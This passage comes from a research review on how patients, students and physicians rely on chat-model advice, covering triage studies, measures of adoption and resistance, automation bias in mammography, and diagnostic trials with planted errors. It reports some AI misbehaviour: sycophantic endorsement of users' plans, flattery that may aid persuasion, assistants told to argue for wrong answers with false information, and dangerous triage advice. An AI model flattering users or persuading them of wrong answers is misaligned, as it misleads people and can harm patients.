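The format can therefore change the measured rate a great deal, but it does not fully explain the original result. The six models did badly on the asthma case without measurements in every format, choosing the emergency department in no more than a third of their answers. The main disagreement about this case is whether the patient needed to go there. A physician who reviewed a sample of replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not accept that this was necessary, since the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. The three doctors in the original study, who had agreed closely on their ratings, thought it was. Because 28 of the 33 original errors concerned asthma, the 52% figure depends heavily on who is right.

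Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not retest ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, but the original data allow a rough comparison. On the same 60 vignettes without the variations, ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer 80.0% of the time, close to the six models' 81.8%. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies.

### People using a chat model at home

In all these tests, researchers or doctors had decided which facts to include, whereas the man with pneumonia would have to decide for himself. He might type that he has a cough and feels terrible, but not mention his blood thinner because he sees no connection.

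Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people use language models for medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024 and gave each one or two of ten invented scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose among five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

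The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that also searches the internet) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
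|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chat model did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chat model users, which means it did so in no more than about 48% of responses. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

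### Where the information was lost

The table shows losses at two stages. With GPT-4o, a relevant condition appeared in the conversations 29 percentage points less often than in the model's solo answers, and in users' final answers at least 31 points less often than in the conversations. The losses were split similarly with Llama 3. With Command R+, most of the loss occurred between the conversation and the user's final answer.

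Some of the first loss occurred because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Missing facts explain only part of the first loss. The researchers had asked the models directly for relevant conditions, but a user who asks only what to do may get sensible advice that names no condition. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which made a broad answer less likely.

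The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model gave a participant in Britain both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In two others, people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, and it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important sign of such a bleed. GPT-4o therefore had some reason to answer differently, though Bean and colleagues treat the difference as inconsistency. The model's advice to the first person was still dangerous, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

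The second loss occurred when users chose among the model's suggestions. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have given about 34%, so users were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones, much like the participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. One of Bean's participants explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

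### What this means for current models

Exam questions, which developers often use to test medical models, did not reveal these problems. Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

Simulated patients were not much better as a test. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Its answers also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, it chose the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none. Its results were almost no help in predicting which scenarios real people would find hard, so a company that relies on simulated patients could easily miss important failures.

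The three models are now old. A more accurate model should help users choose the right level of care, since these models alone were right only 56% of the time and even a user who always followed their advice would often have been wrong. For identifying relevant conditions, more medical knowledge could add very little because the models alone already scored about 95%. Any large improvement there would have to come from the conversation between user and model.

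Newer models may handle the conversation better. Of the free-text replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37% included at least one question for the patient, and 60% made their advice conditional on information the model did not have. The share with a question ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. Nobody answered the questions, so the test could not show whether they lead to better decisions.

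Bean's participants were also not ill. They earned £2.25 and worked from a written scenario, which real patients do not have. Someone in pain might try harder for a good answer, or might be too frightened to describe the symptoms clearly, so it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse.

Experts disagree about what people should do in the meantime. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji reviewed both *Nature Medicine* studies and concluded that patients should not use publicly available models for diagnosis or triage for now. Ranji directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, and is one of the NOHARM researchers. The less strict ChatGPT Health researchers say that people with worsening or concerning symptoms, such as chest pain or shortness of breath, should seek care directly, but they do not say that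 everyone should give up AI health tools.

The second position fits the evidence better. Bean's experiment gives people no reason to prefer a 2024 chat model to a good health website, but it did not find that the models made people's decisions about care worse. The ChatGPT Health study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether someone with worsening asthma would have gone to hospital sooner without ChatGPT Health.

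## How often people follow a chat model, including when it is wrong

Many participants in the experiment by Bean and colleagues dropped a relevant condition that the model had suggested and kept an irrelevant one. Researchers call rejecting correct advice underreliance and accepting wrong advice overreliance. One person can do both, so how often people follow a chat model does not show whether it helps them.

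### Measuring reliance

The clearest way to measure how often people follow a chat model is to have them answer a question, show them the model's advice and let them answer again. Suppose an emergency doctor does this for 100 patients, deciding whether to admit each one or send them home, and we later learn which choice was better. Her first decision is right for 60 patients, and the chat model's advice is right for 80.

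| Before she sees the advice | Decisions | What she then does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| She is wrong, the model is right | 30 | Switches in 21 | 21 |
| She is right, the model is wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in 4 | 4 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

When she was wrong and the model was right, she switched to the model's answer in 21 of 30 cases, an adoption rate for correct advice of 70%. When she was right and the model was wrong, she kept her own answer in 4 of 10 cases, a resistance rate to wrong advice of 40%. The advice raised her accuracy from 60% to 75%. She would have reached 80% by copying the model every time, and 90% by following it only when it was right.

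She switched in 27 of the 40 disagreements. A colleague who also switched 27 times, but always to a right answer, would end with 87 right decisions, so the switching rate alone is a poor measure of how well someone uses advice.

If *a* is the adoption rate and *r* the resistance rate, the change in the number of right decisions is

*a* × (cases where only the model is right) − (1 − *r*) × (cases where only the person is right).

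For the doctor, this is 0.7 × 30 − 0.6 × 10, a gain of 15 right decisions. If she followed a worse model at the same rates, and it was right in 10 of the disagreements and wrong in 30, she would lose 11.

Some researchers show the advice together with the question and record only whether the final answer matches it. This measures agreement, which is always at least as common as switching. The doctor's final answer matches the model's in 87 of the 100 decisions, although she changed her mind in only 27. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used this measure with 199 people, who each saw a chatbot's answers to six factual questions. The researchers chose at random which three answers would be wrong, so they could still compare the effects of right and wrong advice. Participants could search the web, but they still accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right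 ones. Some people rejected right answers because they thought the question was too hard for a chatbot, and others never doubted the chatbot. Of the 199 people, 82 visited an ordinary website for all six questions, and 63 never visited one.

### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

People's stated trust in a chat model is easier to measure than their reliance on its advice, but the two can differ. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe trust as an attitude and reliance as an action in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. In one experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students had just learned that an assistant had been wrong four times in a row. On the next question, 61% of them still ended up with its answer. The students then rated how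 likely they would be to follow its advice in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

People's trust ratings also don't show whether their trust leads to good decisions. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate than others when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Across all the questions, these effects cancelled out, so trust did not predict accuracy.

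Liu and colleagues logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people using a chat model whose replies contained planted errors. Those who let more errors through tended to copy and paste often and to skip reading the task at the start. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 15 people set up a Windows computer with help from a chatbot that began to give bad security advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight followed all of the bad advice, and four followed some of it.

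### Older findings on advice from people and machines

People usually give too little weight to advice from others. When they estimate a number, they move only about a third of the way towards the adviser's figure, although moving halfway would be more accurate, according to a summary in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026).

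In 2015, psychologists described algorithm aversion, a tendency to rely on a computer's advice less than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm appreciation, described in 2019, is a tendency to rely on it too much. The two findings seem to conflict, but Jones and colleagues note that either can occur, depending on the circumstances.

In most of these older experiments, the advice was a number, a choice between two options or a fixed piece of text. A chat model can also give reasons, answer objections and praise the user. This could help people notice bad advice, because a poor argument is easier to spot than a poor number, but it could also make bad advice more convincing.

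### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn to rely less on an assistant that keeps making mistakes. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and stated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

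The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, never, or (in some experiments) half the time. It agreed with the participant on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's answer.

The third experiment is the most informative because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 American students to receive either no feedback or feedback that showed the right answer after each question. Some students had a conversation with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the assistant argued for a wrong answer in every group. The table shows how many students gave up a right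 answer to follow it.

| Form of advice | Feedback | Followed an assistant that had always been right | Followed an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who received feedback learned to distrust an assistant with a bad record. The record made no detectable difference among students who received no feedback, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The resistance rates in the four conversation groups were 33%, 79%, 62% and 52%.

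The lowest of these, 33%, is for students who had feedback and an accurate assistant. They had just seen it answer four out of four questions correctly, and had learned that they were wrong about two they had felt sure about. They therefore had good reason to doubt their own answer to the fifth, even if they felt confident in it. For the same reason, people find it hard to resist a reliable adviser's rare mistakes. A doctor who has checked a chat model many times and found it right will be badly placed to catch its next error.

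People resisted much less when they were unsure of their own answers. The first two experiments used the same procedure, but the fifth question was one of those the student had been least confident about, and the assistant was right about half the time. In the first, 123 students received feedback and ended up with the assistant's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second, 128 students received no feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Jones and colleagues estimate that students this unsure would have changed their answers about 40% of the time by chance.

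People relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. The researchers had expected people to start out cautious and gain trust as the assistant proved reliable.

### What conversation adds to a bare answer

On the fifth question of the third experiment, where the assistant's advice was wrong, 42% of students followed it after a conversation and 17% after a hint. Conversation made the wrong advice much more persuasive, but the reason is less clear. The hints contained no arguments, and the instructions described them as coming from "an experimental AI assistant", whereas students in the conversation groups expected "an advisor". A fixed paragraph of reasons, also described as coming from "an advisor", might have persuaded as many students as the conversation did.

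There is also little evidence that conversation adds to the trust an assistant earns from a good record. When students received feedback, a good record multiplied the odds that they followed the assistant by about 7.6 in conversations and 5.2 with hints, a difference that could be due to chance. Students may simply have learned how reliable the assistant's answers were, as they would have with any other signal.

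Conversation also had a benefit, which appears in the first four questions. When students without feedback disagreed with the assistant in conversation, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. With hints, they switched 25% and 32% of the time. At these rates, if the student started out right in half of 100 disagreements and the assistant was right in the other half, the student would end up right in about 67 after a conversation and 47 after a hint. Students may have been able to notice flaws in the assistant's arguments for a wrong answer, while hints gave them no arguments to examine.

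This protection depended on how sure people were. Jones and colleagues pooled the questions on which the assistant's record could not have influenced the comparison. A right answer was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a wrong one among people who were 90% confident, but only about one point more persuasive among those who were 50% confident. Unsure people, who are often the ones who consult a chat model, therefore had almost no protection. Confidence was also unreliable, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

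### AI advisers compared with human ones

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. Their final answer matched the adviser's 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% when it was a person. These figures include questions on which the adviser had agreed with them from the start.

The fifth question gives a better comparison, because the adviser always disagreed and was right about half the time. People followed GPT-5 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. If exactly half the advice had been right, people would have ended up with the right answer about 58% of the time with GPT-5 and 66% with a human adviser. However, the difference in how well people separated right advice from wrong could be due to chance.

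The human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for GPT-5, and they made false statements in 35% of conversations even when they were defending the right answer. The result might be quite different for a senior colleague who knows the subject. A good record also increased participants' willingness to follow GPT-5 far more than their willingness to follow people. On the fifth question, participants followed GPT-5 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

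Across the experiments, AI assistants that flattered participants in their first message were more likely to persuade them. The researchers did not vary flattery themselves, so it may not have been the cause. In the three student experiments, participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject got more of its questions right, but they were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this finding may not extend to real experts.

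### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer, as the doctor can by calling a specialist. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline, in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they did not know.

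The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, which answered nearly all of them incorrectly, although stronger models often got most of them right. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. In the second, which used stored answers in case the live model failed, people without AI declined 44% and those who could consult it declined 3%.

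The other three experiments added payments for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
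| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI's wrong answers often replaced correct answers that people would have given on their own. In the groups without money at stake, people got 27.5% of all questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI. Because people were assigned to groups at random, this means that at least about two thirds of the answers they would otherwise have got right became errors. The resistance rate to wrong advice was therefore at most about one third.

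Financial incentives helped a little in the fourth experiment, reducing the average number of times people asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. But based on the figures in the table, people who could consult the AI would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those who could not.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people willing to respond at a lower level of certainty. Their data also fit the simpler explanation that people believed the AI. In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Someone who is 76% sure should answer if a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. On this view, participants were too confident, but it was reasonable for them to answer given how confident they were.

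The researchers argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know this, and many had probably used chat models that answer most factual questions correctly. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, fewer replies of "I don't know" would have been an improvement. The experiments show that people fail to notice when a chat model is answering questions it cannot answer reliably, at least when they know little about the subject themselves.

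### Personal advice and what people do with it

In studies that don't use trivia or puzzles, researchers have less control over the advice but can track participants for longer. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal matter said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

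People did not seem to become more careful when the stakes were higher. Over 60% reported following advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes, and 62% of those who described their problem as very severe reported following the advice they received. The share who reported following advice was 77.7% when the model had personal information about the participant and 73.6% when it did not. Participants gained little from following advice on personal matters, as their well-being at the follow-up was no better than the control group's.

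These figures measure how often people followed advice, not how often they relied on it too much. Nobody checked whether the advice was right for each person, so we can't calculate an adoption or resistance rate. The researchers' software replaced any reply it flagged as harmful before the participant saw it, and they estimate that only 0.09% of the model's original messages were potentially harmful. Participants also reported their own behaviour, so someone who already planned to take up running could truthfully say they had followed advice to run. This may be one reason why so many in the control group reported following the advice.

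Luettgau and colleagues see no sign of algorithm aversion in their results, but they did not test advice from a person, which people might have followed even more often. People also reject some AI advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, included human advisers and measured a decision about real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

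Participants rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers on both trustworthiness and quality of advice. But their average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Someone who saw only the ratings would probably have expected the AI to have more influence.

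The AI's advice gave people little reason to change their plans, so the result does not show that they ignored it. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and human advisers suggested £35.90. The AI also endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. This comparison is fairer than the one with Reddit users in the study by Cheng and colleagues, and it also suggests that chat models are more sycophantic than people. When the researchers asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. It might have changed more donations if it had argued for giving everything.

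The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Donations were £4.60 lower in the AI group than in the group without advice, with a margin of error of nearly £6 either way. The AI could therefore have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1.

### From the laboratory to real decisions

People can follow wrong advice at high rates and still get most AI-assisted decisions right. The 67% in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues applies only to cases where the person was right and the assistant was wrong. If this happens in 3 of the doctor's 100 decisions and she follows the model in two thirds of them, two of her right decisions become wrong. The model could easily make up for this by correcting her in other cases. The net effect depends on how accurate she and the model are, and on her two reliance rates.

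She is also unlikely to get the feedback that helped the students. If she admits the man with pneumonia and he recovers, she will not find out whether he would have recovered at home. If she discharges him and he gets worse, he may go to another hospital. Even a death would not prove that the advice was bad, since a patient with a 12% risk sometimes dies after a sound decision. She is closer to the students who received no feedback, who trusted an assistant with a bad record as much as one with a good record.

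The evidence on this point comes from undergraduates at one American university, whose average age was about 21. Jones and colleagues ran only one experiment with older adults, and they gave every participant feedback. Physicians know far more about their subject and are responsible for the outcome, so their reliance has to be measured separately.

The stakes were also low. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for right answers, and Marcoccia and colleagues offered 10 cents. That small payment made people more careful, and the fear of harming a patient might have a much larger effect. But real decisions also bring time pressure and fatigue, which could make people less likely to question advice. People report following high-stakes advice about as often as other advice, which gives some reason to doubt that high stakes alone are enough to make people more careful, although the researchers did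 not assign the stakes at random.

Most importantly, Jones and colleagues told their assistants to argue for a given answer as persuasively as possible and allowed them to use false information. Without such instructions, an ordinary chat model that makes a mistake may back down when the user objects. Even with them, the models gave up their position in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer. The experiments may therefore overstate how often an ordinary model would talk someone out of a right answer.

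They could understate the harm done when a model agrees with a user's mistake, because the assistant always disagreed with the participant on the question that mattered most, whereas ordinary chat models often endorse what the user already thinks. When the doctor and the model are both wrong, as in the last row of the table of 100 decisions, she has no advice to adopt or resist, so neither rate counts the case. But the model's agreement still does harm if it persuades her not to call a specialist she would otherwise have called.

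## What happens when physicians use chat models

Older research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, gives reason to doubt that physicians reject bad medical advice more often than students or online volunteers do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical software.

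### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly, as reported by Sánchez.

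| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well. Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time.

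The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes any benefit from right ones. The researchers did not test radiologists without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reports, so the size of each effect is unknown. If the inexperienced group would have scored 65% without AI, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by 45, so harm accounts for only three quarters of the 60-point gap. The AI's 30% error rate was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

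In a later study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They also looked at these cases less closely, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A missing prompt can therefore also mislead a reader. This matters for chat models because most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found in models' treatment plans were omissions.

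AI can still improve screening overall. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women in which readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading.

Regular use may also make physicians worse at working without AI. At four Polish centres, experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before it came into routine use, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so changes in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

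### Early trials of GPT-4

A chat model can discuss a case at length, unlike a mammography aid that suggests a single category. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial from late 2023 that tested whether this helps physicians. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

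Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The comparison favored GPT-4, so it may overstate how much of the model's potential help the physicians wasted. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the physicians wrote theirs on the spot, and 14 of the 50 had used ChatGPT once or never. The marking scheme also gave up to two points for the findings supporting each diagnosis and up to two more for those against it, but only two for the final diagnosis. This rewarded complete written answers, which a language model produces easily and a physician with ten minutes per case may not. The model's adjusted advantage over physicians without it was 16 points, with an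 interval from 2 to 30.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the trial matters now mainly because it led researchers to look for better ways of working with a model. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring with a customised GPT-4. The researchers instructed the model to analyse each case independently, then list where it and the physician agreed and disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave their own first.

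Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. The 43 physicians who saw it second averaged 75% with their usual resources and 82% after seeing the analysis. Their 7-point gain includes any benefit from reconsidering the case, but the 10-point difference between the AI-first group's score and that 75% does not. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either group's score with AI.

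Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the 2024 result to how they organised the collaboration, because the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. They may be right, but they did not give any physicians ordinary ChatGPT for comparison. Their participants were also more used to such tools, with about 39% using generative AI at least weekly, while 16% of those in the earlier trial used ChatGPT that often.

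The second opinion was also less independent than intended. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. The physician's diagnoses probably influenced the AI's list, much as GPT-4o followed the supposed reading of some embolism reports. Such influence makes a second opinion less likely to catch a mistake.

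Showing physicians the AI's suggestion first has its own risk, however. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, particularly when it came with a language model's explanation. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, deference usually helped because the model scored higher than physicians did without it. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. But the same deference would do harm on a case where the model is wrong.

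### Errors planted in the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's errors affect physicians' diagnoses. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In mid-2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

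The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors.

Both groups had AI advice, so the 14-point gap does not measure how much using AI lowers scores compared with working without it. Part of the gap comes from the second group getting good advice on only three of the six cases. Suppose physicians would score 70% on their own and 85% with good advice. If the second group recognised and ignored every planted error, they would score 85% on the three cases with good advice and 70% on the three with errors. Their average would be 77.5%, which is 7.5 points below the first group's.

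An earlier trial in Pakistan gives a rough estimate of the missing baseline. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training averaged 71.4% when they could use a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources only. If the physicians in the planted-error trial would also have scored about 43% without ChatGPT, even the group given the errors did much better with it. The trials may have differed in their cases and participants, so this comparison is not conclusive.

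The planted errors probably misled some physicians. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group's first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the altered ones.

Sánchez points out that the trial also cannot show that the training was useless, because every participant had completed it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added warning signals for physicians with AI training.

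### Wrong answers with citations

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) instead used errors that its system, CORA, made itself. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook and cites the passages it uses. In the experiment, it ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model from Meta that a hospital could run on its own computers.

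Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported that answer, then kept or changed their own. This produced 736 decisions.

| First answer | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right (521) | 498 | 23 |
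| Wrong (215) | 110 | 105 |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Physicians corrected almost five wrong answers for every right answer they gave up.

The physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). They therefore did not simply copy CORA, although copying would have served them better on average. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%).

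Wrong advice did not cause all 23 reversals. In 17 of them, physicians gave up a right answer when CORA disagreed with them. In the other six, they must have chosen the same right answer as CORA and then changed it.

Physicians were much more likely to follow CORA when they thought at least one of its citations supported its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
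|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer in place of a wrong one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues describe the second row as a fall in resistance from 92% to 34.8%. The difference is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain because the two percentages are based on only 25 and 23 decisions. Their 95% confidence intervals are 79% to 100% and 17% to 53%.

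More importantly, the physicians judged which citations were supportive, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been readier to see support for CORA's. Some questions may also have been hard in a way that made physicians unsure of their own answers and made the wrong passage look relevant. The researchers told participants to judge the passages separately from whether they believed CORA's answer, but participants had already seen that answer. The study shows that physicians defer more when they judge the citations supportive, but not that the citations caused the deference. Every participant saw citations, so there was no comparison group without them.

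A causal effect is still plausible. A passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. If the emergency doctor asks whether an antibiotic is safe with the man's blood thinner, a chat model might answer yes and cite a guideline that recommends the antibiotic for pneumonia. The guideline is real and relevant, but if it doesn't mention blood thinners, it doesn't support the answer. The doctor could easily miss this if she only checks that the source exists and is about pneumonia.

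Resistance also led physicians to reject correct answers. Among the disagreements in which one side was right and the physician saw no supporting citation, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. The physicians kept 23 of their 25 right answers but rejected 33 of CORA's 50. More deference would have raised their accuracy even in these cases. A hospital that taught its staff to dismiss any answer without a convincing citation would prevent some harmful reversals but leave more mistakes uncorrected.

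Some of the gain in accuracy may not be due to CORA, since some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second look. The questions also came only from the 45% of the collection for which CORA classified the evidence from its search as sufficient. In ordinary use the search would fail more often, as it did in the study of retrieval by Kim and colleagues. A stronger model would also make fewer mistakes for physicians to catch. On the same set of questions, GPT-5 was right 93% of the time with or without retrieval.

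### A simulated consultation

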